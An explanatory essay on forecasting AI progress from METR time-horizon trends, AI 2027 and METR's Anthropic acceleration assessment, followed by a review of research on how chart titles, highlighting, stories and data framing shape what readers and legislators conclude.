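### Extending the line to a month of work

On a logarithmic axis a forecast takes only a ruler. If a model's horizon is now *S* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target of *T* hours after

*d* × log₂(*T*/*S*) months.

A common target is 167 hours, a month of full-time work. In its original paper, METR extended its trend to that point and got 2030. Going from the early Mythos Preview's 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 24 months at METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, or about 12 months at its latest estimate of 3.6. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the target falls in spring 2028 at the slower rate and spring 2027 at the faster one.

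The starting point is also uncertain, so the table uses both ends of the interval for Mythos Preview, as well as the latest published value. Faisal reports that value from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues as a working week, taken here as 40 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 7 | Months, doubling every 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end, Mythos Preview) | 4.3 | 30 | 15 |
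| 16 hours (METR's estimate, Mythos Preview) | 3.4 | 24 | 12 |
| 55 hours (high end, Mythos Preview) | 1.6 | 11 | 6 |
| 40 hours (November value) | 2.1 | 14 | 7 |

Estimates for the same model therefore range from 6 to 30 months. Later data have already made one combination in the table unlikely. If a model had been at 55 hours in April and the fast doubling time had held, the leading models would have reached a month of work by October, but the November figure was about a week.

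Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast date by one doubling time, however distant the target, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows as the target gets further away. Starting from 16 hours, the forecasts for the two doubling times differ by about 12 months for a month of work and by about 24 months for a working year of 2,000 hours.

The slope of a trend line depends on who draws it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, draws three lines from METR's revised data. One doubles every seven months, another doubles every three and a half, and the third returns to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. Its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because the recent speed-up came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training models by trial and error), which companies could not keep doing at that rate. The November doubling time of 3.6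 months shows no slowdown yet.

The 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together, but readers of the post saw a steep climb on the 80% plot up to OpenAI's o3 model and then a return to the earlier slope. One reader suspected that measurement noise was lifting the recent 50% figures.

### What the shaded band covers

Designers often put a shaded band around an extended line. Readers tend to take it as the range of possible futures, but it usually covers much less. METR's intervals, for instance, reflect only how much a model's estimate might change with a different sample of similar tasks. When METR (2026) added more long tasks to its test set in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, though the model had not changed.

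ErnestScribbler found that the intervals widen by a further 14% if the analysis also treats the human completion times as uncertain. A band around a trend line also includes the uncertainty in the line's slope. All of this assumes that a straight line on a logarithmic axis is the right shape.

METR has some evidence for an exponential trend. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line on a linear axis or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because, when the data cover only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences in them produce very different ceilings.

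That second reason justifies not fitting a logistic curve, but it is not evidence against a ceiling. Suppose horizons start at one hour and approach a ceiling of 1,000 hours. After four doubling periods, an exponential curve reaches 16 hours and a logistic curve 15.8, a difference too small to detect with error bars of a factor of two. After ten periods, the exponential curve reaches 1,024 hours and the logistic curve 506. The exponential curve then keeps doubling, while the logistic curve levels off near 1,000 hours.

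The band also leaves out uncertainty about what the target means. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. In a January note for METR, Kwa therefore asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. The question has no answer because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, but a chart can still show a line passing through "3 years".

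### AI 2027 and the parameter that moves the date

The best-known extrapolated trend line is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Few people who extrapolate trends go back to check their forecasts, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so for the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that the quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

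Their successor, the AI Futures Model, replaced the story with a calculation of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's note gives the range as 2028 to 2050.

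This parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. In a simplified version measured in months, the horizon starts at 16 hours, the target is a working year (seven doublings), and the first doubling takes seven months. If every doubling takes equally long, the target is 49 months away. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 37 months away, and if each takes 10% more, 66 months. In the 10%-less case, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, by which time the horizon is infinite. The real model measures difficulty in effective compute instead of months, which combines computing power with better algorithms.

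Kwa thinks there is a good argument for an infinite time horizon. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no longest task, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The dispute is about when that will happen. METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to under four, but we can't yet tell from the data whether the trend speeds up with every doubling or changed pace once, in 2024.

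The forecasters concede much of this. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This avoids the question about the horizon but still relies on extending a trend line.

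Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It moved partly because measured growth was faster, and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months each. A chart that showed only the new date would hide that part of the change came from lowering the requirement.

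### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 a new number replaced the time horizon at the center of these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is improving its models, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

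METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the interval. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

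Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge which interpretation is best, so they have to rely on METR, which has earned some trust by publishing its uncertainty and its list of redactions.

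Two readers could take opposite headlines from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, extended the estimate a day later. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the steps:

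- Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If computing power grows as before, software progress must speed up by more than two times to double the total, perhaps by 2.5 to 3.
- Software progress in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, about 4 to 9 times.
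- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed by now may be about 10 times.

If this speed-up compounds, Cotra writes, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Small differences at the start of this chain become large ones at the end. If software normally supplies half of all progress, doubling the total requires three times the software progress, and so nine times the work. By the same steps, multiplying the total by 1.3, METR's figure, requires 2.6 times the work, and tripling it requires 25 times. A range whose top is a little over twice its bottom becomes one whose top is nearly ten times its bottom, before any compounding.

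Cotra notes that a speed-up of about 10 times agrees well with the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff informally report for themselves. These reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized its use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing, and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

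In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that METR's figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They said they published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), another commentator who expects rapid progress, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Congress, unlike other readers, could demand the redacted material, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena it. Mowshowitz also explains that the slope depends on models the public has never used. With public models alone, one could argue that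 progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that argument fails once the points for internal models are added.

By contrast, Naam reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extended METR line would predict. The two companies published different measures of different work, so both results could be right. An official who saw only one chart would have no reason to suspect the other existed.

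### When not extending the line misleads

Policymakers still have reason to pay attention to trend lines. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth looked faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks in the set at least once.

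Simply extending the trend line would have given a more accurate forecast than Cotra's. METR published its 131-day doubling time two weeks after that forecast. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, that rate gives about 40 hours at the end of December 2026, and models had already reached about a working week in the November report.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's estimate was well above that. Cotra's revised guess in March was a horizon of over 100 hours by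 the end of 2026, which now looks high, though newer models may get closer.

A law written around today's figure assumes that the figure will hold, so an official who refuses to extrapolate is still making a forecast. A rule drafted in November 2025 around a five-hour horizon would have been wrong by a factor of eight a year later, a bigger error than Cotra's or Greenblatt's. A briefing can avoid both mistakes by printing several dates, each with its starting value and doubling time, along with the new measurement that would rule one of them out.

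## How titles, highlighting and stories change what readers conclude

Titles, highlighting and stories affect which quantity readers think matters, while axes and trend lines affect how they judge a quantity. If a briefing gives several forecast dates, for example, readers will probably remember whichever one the title mentions. Researchers have measured the effects of titles, highlighting and stories by changing the words or colors around a chart without changing its numbers.

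### Four layers of a chart

Framing means presenting facts so that one interpretation stands out. In *Visualization Rhetoric*, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2011) examined 51 professionally made narrative visualizations, many from news outlets such as the *New York Times* and the BBC, and listed the techniques that made one reading more likely than another. They use "rhetoric" as a neutral term. They argue that every chart is partly rhetorical, even if its designer didn't mean to persuade anyone, because drawing a chart always means simplifying.

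They divide a chart into four layers, and AI charts contain examples of framing in all four. The lowest layer is the data, where the designer decides which figures to include and how to group them. For example, the designer can include or omit Anthropic's internal models, a choice that Mowshowitz explained can change the slope.

The second layer is the visual form, which is how a chart turns numbers into positions, sizes and colors. Elon Musk's bar chart without a vertical axis is an example.

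Text is the third layer that affects how people interpret a chart. Cropping METR's warning out of a screenshot of its time-horizon chart changes how people read the newest data points, even though the data are the same.

The last layer is interactivity. Suppose a website opens the time-horizon chart at a 50% success rate and puts the 80% version behind a button. Visitors who never press the button will see only the longer horizons. An interactive chart has to open on some view, so designers can't avoid this choice.

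Political charts often combine the layers. The website of the Republican House leader John Boehner carried an organizational chart of the Democrats' health plan that was so cluttered it made the plan look disorganized. The graphic designer Robert Palmer replied with a tidy version. A chart of an energy tax from Boehner's office repeated the label "Higher prices" side by side when one would have been enough. Hullman and Diakopoulos suggest that a designer may prefer many mild techniques to a single strong one because the result looks less biased.

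They also noticed that designers expressed uncertainty more often in words than with error bars, so people who copy only the picture often omit the uncertainty. But they ran no experiments, so their list doesn't show how strongly any technique affects readers.

### Two true titles for one chart

Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, tested titles on two charts about American policy. One showed how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, both in total and as a share of population. The United States ranked third by number and last by share. The other showed that over about fifty years the US defense budget had drifted upward in constant dollars but fallen as a percentage of the economy. Each chart could therefore have two accurate titles that suggested opposite conclusions.

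The researchers recruited 104 people through a paid online panel that matched the US population in age, gender, income, education and ethnicity. Each person saw both charts, one under a title that agreed with their existing view and the other under a title that didn't. They had to look at each chart for at least 30 seconds and answer factual questions about it. Later, with the chart out of sight, they wrote down its main message.

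| Title the person saw | Message favored the policy | Message opposed the policy | Neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored the policy | 52 | 13 | 48 |
| Opposed the policy | 11 | 25 | 49 |

Of the 101 messages that took a side, 77 took the same side as the title. Cramér's V for the table is 0.37, a moderate effect, where 0 means that title and message are unrelated and 1 means that they always go together. Nearly half the messages were neutral, so a slanted title doesn't determine what every reader concludes.

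None of the slanted messages had to be false. But a reader who concludes from the defense title that military spending is falling has drawn too broad a conclusion, because the data show a fall only relative to the size of the economy.

Few people noticed that the title had influenced them. A third could not remember either title, though many of these had already written its claim as the chart's main message. One of them said the title was "not important enough to save to memory". At least 80% called the information neutral, whether or not the title matched their opinion. The usual reason they gave was that it consisted of statistics.

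People also write slanted titles without meaning to. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 111 other people wrote 888 titles for the two charts. Of the 213 classifiable titles that were meant to be neutral, 62 were still slanted. Kong and colleagues attribute some of this to the writers' own opinions, but the evidence is weak, because 26 of the slanted titles agreed with their writer's view and 18 disagreed, a split that chance could easily produce. The writers had also just written slanted titles on request, which may have influenced their neutral ones. Whatever the cause, a slanted title on an AI chart is poor evidence that someone set out to mislead.

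### When the title and the chart disagree

In the 2018 experiment, the chart showed both sides equally and only the title was one-sided. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019) increased the mismatch between title and chart in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, assigning 100 people to each of two versions of the same charts.

The first version tested highlighting. The designers drew the data behind the title's claim in pale gray dots and the opposing data in a dark, solid color. About 34% of the messages that people recalled matched the title, and only 14% matched the highlighted data. The rest named only the topic. In the second version, the designers removed the data behind the title's claim, so nobody could check the title against the chart. Even then, 32% of the messages matched the title and 21% matched the chart.

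Words therefore influenced people more than color did. But the title had much less influence than in 2018, when 65% of the messages reflected it. Some readers do not accept a title when the chart visibly contradicts it.

Slanted titles don't make many readers suspicious. Depending on the chart and the version, between 72% and 87% of people still called the information neutral. In the version with the missing data, 60% of responses rated the title appropriate. People were most likely to see bias when the refugee title contradicted their own opinion, so the readers most likely to notice a slanted title are often those who already disagree with it.

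A headline such as "AI can now do a week's work" above METR's chart resembles the second version. The chart covers only self-contained technical tasks, so it can't confirm or refute a claim about work in general. None of these experiments used an AI chart, but readers are probably no more likely to notice a missing measure of office work than a missing measure of defense spending.

Titles can also help readers. Kong and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Borkin and colleagues, which found that people look longest at a chart's text, especially its title, and recall the main message more accurately when the title states it. A vague title is therefore a poor replacement for a slanted one, because it gives up that benefit.

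Annotations can also lead people to different conclusions from the same chart, Georgia Tech reports, citing a study by its researchers and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. Cindy Xiong, who worked on the study, says people question things less when they see them visualized.

### Bars that look like causes

Students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades. This doesn't show that breakfast raises grades, because organized students may be more likely both to eat breakfast and to study. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether the form of a chart makes people more likely to infer causation from a correlation like this.

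They generated 100 points with a correlation of 0.6 and relabeled them to fit four topics, ranging from smoking and lung cancer to the use of Internet Explorer and murder rates. The 136 participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw a bar chart, a line chart, a scatter plot and a short text, all on different topics. The bar chart and the text split the data into two groups and gave only each group's average.

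When people wrote their conclusions in their own words, 39% drew a causal conclusion from the text and 34% from the bar chart, compared with 21% from the scatter plot and 18% from the line chart. These mistakes came from people who could read the charts, because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed questions about reading them.

People also rated their agreement with a causal statement from 0 to 100, averaging 77 for bar charts and 67 for scatter plots. The topic mattered far more than the format. How plausible the causal link seemed to begin with accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared), compared with about 3% for the format.

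A second experiment, with 129 people, showed that the bar chart in the first had looked so causal because it reduced the data to two averages. The researchers replaced the topics with letters, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge, then split the data into two, eight or sixteen groups and drew them as bars, lines or dots. Average agreement with a causal statement was 85 for two groups, 83 for eight and 64 for sixteen. Grouping accounted for 29% of the variation and the shape of the marks for only 2%, with bars looking the least causal.

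Charts about AI and jobs could easily produce this mistake. Suppose that, among 100 companies, those that use more AI tend to cut more jobs, again with a correlation of 0.6. A scatter plot would show some companies that use a lot of AI and cut few jobs. A chart with one bar for "heavy users" and one for "light users" would hide them, although a correlation of 0.6 leaves 64% of the variation in job cuts unexplained. The correlation could also arise because struggling companies both cut jobs and buy AI to save money. Neither chart can show whether AI caused the cuts, but more readers of the bar chart would probably conclude that it did.

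Readers' prior beliefs also affect how closely they examine a chart. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* reports that readers often draw causal conclusions from charts that show only correlations. *Contextualization or Rationalization*, a 2026 follow-up, describes how people commonly accept a pattern that fits their beliefs about causes, adding supporting knowledge of their own, and try to explain away one that conflicts with those beliefs, for instance by suggesting a hidden factor or biased data.

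A legislator who already thinks AI destroys jobs would therefore tend to accept the two bars, while one who doubts it would think of the struggling companies. The doubter reasons better in this case, but might never raise the same objection to a chart showing that companies with more AI hire more people.

### Charts and tables

The experiments so far measured what people thought a chart meant. Advocates usually also want people to change their minds about a policy. Pandey, Manivannan and colleagues (2014) tested whether charts change minds better than tables of the same kind of data. They recruited online workers, used data on video games, corporate taxes and imprisonment, and measured each person's attitude before and after seeing the data.

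According to Xiong and colleagues' summary of the experiment *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, charts persuaded more than tables when people had no strong view, and tables persuaded more when people strongly opposed the message. In slides about the experiment with the same title, Fratamico (2014) notes that people who did not change their minds cited their core beliefs and skepticism about the data.

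Other researchers had made the bolder claim that adding even a trivial graph to an advertisement makes it more convincing. Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, repeated the experiment behind this claim four times. According to Kong and colleagues, the graphs had a small effect on how well people understood the data and no effect on persuasion.

These results are compatible if charts persuade by adding information. A trivial graph adds no information to the sentence beside it, whereas a chart that replaces a table may let people see a trend they would have missed in rows of figures. Dragicevic and Jansen quote Pandey's team as unsure whether the charts worked by making more information available or simply by being visual.

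The effects are even smaller on policies that people already have opinions about. In Kong and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the titles changed what people took the charts to mean, but the researchers found no significant effect on attitudes toward refugees or defense spending. In just over half the cases, people gave the same answer on the seven-point scale before and after seeing the chart.

The published counts are consistent with a small effect. After the refugee title that favored admitting more people, 18 participants moved toward that policy and 3 moved away. After the opposing title, 13 moved toward admitting more people and 10 moved away. The defense chart had no such pattern, and an experiment with 104 people is too small to show whether the difference on refugees was real.

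### Stories about people

Data stories may change attitudes less than designers expect. Liem, Perin and Wood (2020) tested this in *Structure and Empathy in Visual Data Storytelling*, on the subject of immigration. They compared a visual story about individual migrants, designed to create empathy, with a story about migrants as groups and an interactive chart with no story. They ran two online experiments with 300 people each, using attitude questions from the European Social Survey, a long-running survey of public opinion. Results differed somewhat between the conditions, but the effects on attitudes were smaller than the researchers had expected, and they advised designers to lower their expectations of data stories.

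In *Pushing the (Visual) Narrative*, Heyer, Raveendranath and Reda asked some readers of a data story about the opioid epidemic to state their beliefs before seeing the data. These readers were more surprised by the data, but their attitudes hardly changed.

The most detailed recent test is Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov's *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026). They recruited 800 Americans through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants, and analyzed answers from 783 of them. Everyone saw the same two bar charts of deaths and incidents in US mass shootings from 2001 to 2024, and only the text differed. One group saw a title giving the total number of deaths, 949. Another saw the same title plus a label marking the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. A third saw the label with a title that began with the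 19 children killed there.

| Text on the chart | Change in mood (nine-point scale) | Support for stricter gun laws afterward (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths in the title | −1.28 | 4.06 |
| Total deaths, with Uvalde labeled | −1.21 | 4.06 |
| Uvalde in the title, with the label | −1.77 | 4.11 |

The title about Uvalde made people feel distinctly worse, while the label alone made no difference. Support for stricter gun laws barely differed between the groups, and chance could easily explain the differences (p = 0.23). The sample was large enough that a direct effect of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely. But average support was already above 4 out of 5, so it had little room to rise.

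The researchers also report that the Uvalde title had an indirect effect on opinion through mood. People whose mood fell further ended up slightly more in favor of stricter laws, even after allowing for their earlier views and ideology. The indirect effect was 0.013 of a point on a five-point scale, too small to matter. It is also open to doubt, because the researchers assigned titles at random but could not assign moods. People who care more about the subject may both feel worse and become firmer in their views.

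A drawback of the Uvalde title was that it made the chart seem more in favor of gun control than the total did, though the data were identical. The title also described the shootings as "devastating families", so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming an event from the effect of emotional wording.

An advocate with a chart of AI-assisted cyberattacks faces the same choice between giving the total and naming one hospital that had to turn patients away. The experiment suggests that naming the hospital would upset readers more and make the chart look more partisan, but change few opinions on regulation.

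Emotion and persuasion can move in opposite directions. In *Investigating How Music Affects Persuasion, Engagement, and Emotion in Data Videos*, Gomasta, Jasim and colleagues (2026) showed 257 online workers a video about the global water crisis with its original music, specially composed music or no music. The original music made the video more persuasive, yet people reported stronger emotions without music. The specially composed music had mixed effects on persuasion and may have made the video less engaging. The team avoided polarizing topics such as gun control because people tend to overlook evidence that contradicts their views on them. This choice of topic may help explain why the video could persuade viewers.

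Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Assessing Affective Objectives for Communicative Visualizations*, conclude that designers should not take an emotional response as a sign that they have changed someone's attitude. They recommend measuring the attitude directly by showing different versions to different people. They also warn that impersonal charts and large population statistics can numb readers, so replacing the hospital example with a bare total has a drawback too.

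### Story-enhanced charts on harder questions

A chart can also leave legislators unable to judge the evidence, even if it doesn't change their opinions. In *Piecing Data Connections Together Like a Puzzle*, Milesi, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025) tested whether storytelling techniques help people think about data or only help them understand the main message.

The researchers took four charts about colonial empires, territorial control, the strength of governments and tax revenue, topics they expected most people to find unfamiliar. They made a plain version and a story-enhanced version of each. The enhanced versions had highlighting, annotations and titles that explained the main point, while a footnote gave readers of the plain versions the same background information. Each of the 128 participants worked with two plain charts and two enhanced ones, answering eight questions per chart.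 The researchers had sorted the questions by difficulty using Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks that teachers use.

| Type of question | Correct with plain charts | Correct with story-enhanced charts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a data point | 84% | 89% |
| Understand the message | 71% | 86% |
| Apply the information | 41% | 46% |
| Analyze it | 46% | 42% |
| Evaluate it | 24% | 23% |

Only the 15-point gain in understanding was statistically significant. The storytelling helped people grasp the point the author had chosen, but there is no sign that it helped them analyze or evaluate the data, and no good evidence that it hurt. So few people got the evaluation questions right with either version that a difference would have been hard to detect.

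People reached correct answers to the harder questions a little faster with the enhanced charts. On analysis questions, the typical time was 37 seconds instead of 39, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

The participants also wrote short texts that combined two charts. Those who worked from enhanced charts wrote about 29% fewer sentences evaluating the information, and Milesi and colleagues think people may be less inclined to question a chart that comes with a story. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and amounts to one sentence in every five texts, so more research is needed to tell whether the effect is real.

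A well-told AI chart will probably help a legislative aide identify a point, such as the length of the tasks that the newest model completes. The aide may then feel better prepared than the chart warrants to evaluate whether the results justify a licensing law.

### What people remember the next day

All these experiments measured reactions within minutes, but a legislator may vote weeks after a briefing. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) measured how much the effects of stories and statistics fade over a day. They told people about imaginary products, giving some a statistic about how many reviews were positive and others a story about one reviewer's experience. People then estimated how likely a randomly chosen review was to be positive, once immediately and again a day later. By then, the average effect on people's beliefs had faded by 73% for statistics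 and 32% for stories.

Suppose a statistic and a story each shift a belief by 10 points during a briefing. If their effects fade at these rates, 2.7 points of the statistic's effect remain the next day, compared with 6.8 points of the story's. A statistic that initially shifted the belief by 20 points would still have less effect the next day (5.4 points) than the story.

The economists attribute this to memory. People recall a story more easily when they later encounter something that resembles its details, while other information on the same subject makes recall harder. A legislator who has heard about a hospital shut down by hackers may well think of it whenever someone mentions a hospital, but may struggle to recall the number of attacks per year because the briefing contained so many other numbers.

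The percentages don't transfer directly to AI policy. They measure changes over only one day in beliefs about imaginary products, which are easy to change since nobody has a stake in them. The results do suggest that tests run minutes after a briefing underestimate the anecdote's influence relative to the chart's.

### Why the takeaway moves more than the attitude

Framing a chart reliably changes what readers take from it, how they respond emotionally and what they remember, but it has little or no effect on their settled attitudes.

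People who had never seen figures on Syrian refugees relied heavily on the chart's title when they wrote down what the chart showed, because they had no other information to draw on. But their views on whether to admit more refugees rested on years of news, their values and often their party. Those views also concerned what the government should do, which the chart did not show.

A standard model of how people combine evidence puts this in numbers. Someone who sees a chart moves a fraction *w* of the distance between their present view and the view that the chart suggests, where

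*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *c*²).

Here *s* is how unsure the person is of their current view, and *c* is how much they doubt that the chart is a good guide. Suppose a chart suggests a view three points away from the person's own on a seven-point scale, and *c* is 2. If *s* is also 2, *w* is one half and the person moves 1.5 points. If the person is much surer, with *s* at 0.5, *w* is about 0.06 and they move less than 0.2 points.

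The 2018 title experiment was too small to reliably detect a shift of 0.18 points. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so an experiment would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift that size. Between 38 and 66 people saw each title. Groups that small are enough to rule out large effects on settled attitudes but not small ones, and a small effect could still matter if millions of people saw the chart.

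The usual method may hide some change, because someone who has just answered a question about refugees may repeat the answer a few minutes later to seem consistent. People who guess the purpose of an experiment may instead give the answer they think the researchers want, which would exaggerate the effect.

How far this applies to AI depends on how settled people's opinions about it are. Most of the null results come from immigration, gun control and defense, which Americans have argued about for decades. Fewer people have a firm position on licensing AI developers, and Pandey's experiment suggests that charts persuade best when people don't have one. On COVID-19, which was a new issue in 2020, the experiments with logarithmic axes got conflicting results on whether a chart's scale changed people's policy preferences. A lawmaker who is new to AI may be easier to persuade than these studies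 imply, but one who has already campaigned on it probably won't be.

What readers conclude can also matter when their attitudes stay the same. Two legislators who both favor some regulation may leave a briefing with different beliefs, one that AI can do a week's work and the other that it succeeds at self-contained programming tasks half the time. They will probably ask different questions at the next hearing and may support different bills.

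### Who took part

Nearly all participants in these experiments were paid online volunteers, many recruited through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The panels in the two title experiments matched the US population on several characteristics. Participants in the experiment by Milesi and colleagues were 24 on average, and about three-quarters had attended college. Some of the experiments took only minutes, and no participant had to make or defend a decision afterward.

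Officials differ from the people studied in ways that could shift the results in either direction. They have staff who can check a chart, and they often hear from opponents who will point out what it leaves out. But they also have public positions to protect, which may make them quicker to explain away an unwelcome chart. Only experiments on officials can show how far these findings apply to them.

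## How legislators and officials respond to evidence and stories

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested whether stories or expertise do more to get lawmakers' attention on a technical subject. In late 2021, they randomly assigned about 7,300 American state legislators to receive different emails about artificial intelligence, sent on behalf of a nonpartisan think tank. Some contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only introduced the think tank and linked to its website.

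The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Engagement was 28% higher in offices that were sent expert information, and 34% higher in those sent a story, than in offices that got only the introduction. Emails of each kind stressed either economic and technological competition or ethics, and this choice made no difference to engagement in either party.

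### What a 34% increase amounts to

Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate, so the number of offices they represent depends on how many people click on an email that only introduces a think tank. If 5% did (an invented figure), and the researchers split the offices equally among the three kinds of email, about 2,430 each, then about 122 offices engaged with the introduction, 156 with expert information and 163 with a story. Even if stories and expert information worked equally well, chance would produce a gap of more than seven offices between them in about two-thirds of such experiments.

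The tie between stories and expert information doesn't depend on the assumption that 5% of control offices engaged. With groups of this size, the difference would be statistically significant only if nearly half had engaged, which is implausible for an unsolicited email. But a tie in one experiment doesn't prove that the two work equally well. In the 5% example, the data are consistent with stories being anywhere from about a sixth less effective than expert information to about a quarter more effective.

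In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the effect of stories at 30% instead of 34%. The post also has the heading "Narratives can be just as persuasive as expert information" and suggests that stories help legislators get up to speed quickly. Clicks and webinar attendance measure attention, but they don't show whether anyone believed the story, learned anything from it or voted differently, or whether a legislator can read a chart. The heading overreaches in scope, by the definition used for charts.

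In a similar trial, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment, with a link to a one-page policy brief. Offices opened the first email 22.8% of the time when it offered figures for their own state and the cost to public services, 14.8% when it offered state figures alone, and 18.5% when it offered national figures. The version affected opening rates among Democrats but not Republicans. It made no difference to how many offices then clicked on the brief, so a higher opening rate can be a weak sign of interest.

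The abstract describes the gap between 22.8% and 14.8% as 42.6%, which is the eight-point difference divided by the average of the two rates. Most readers would divide by the lower rate and get 54%. The gap is also less certain than it looks, because Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once they accounted for this.

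In an earlier survey, legislators said local relevance was extremely important to them, but the email with only state figures had the lowest open rate. Anyone who designs briefings around what officials say they want should probably also check what officials open.

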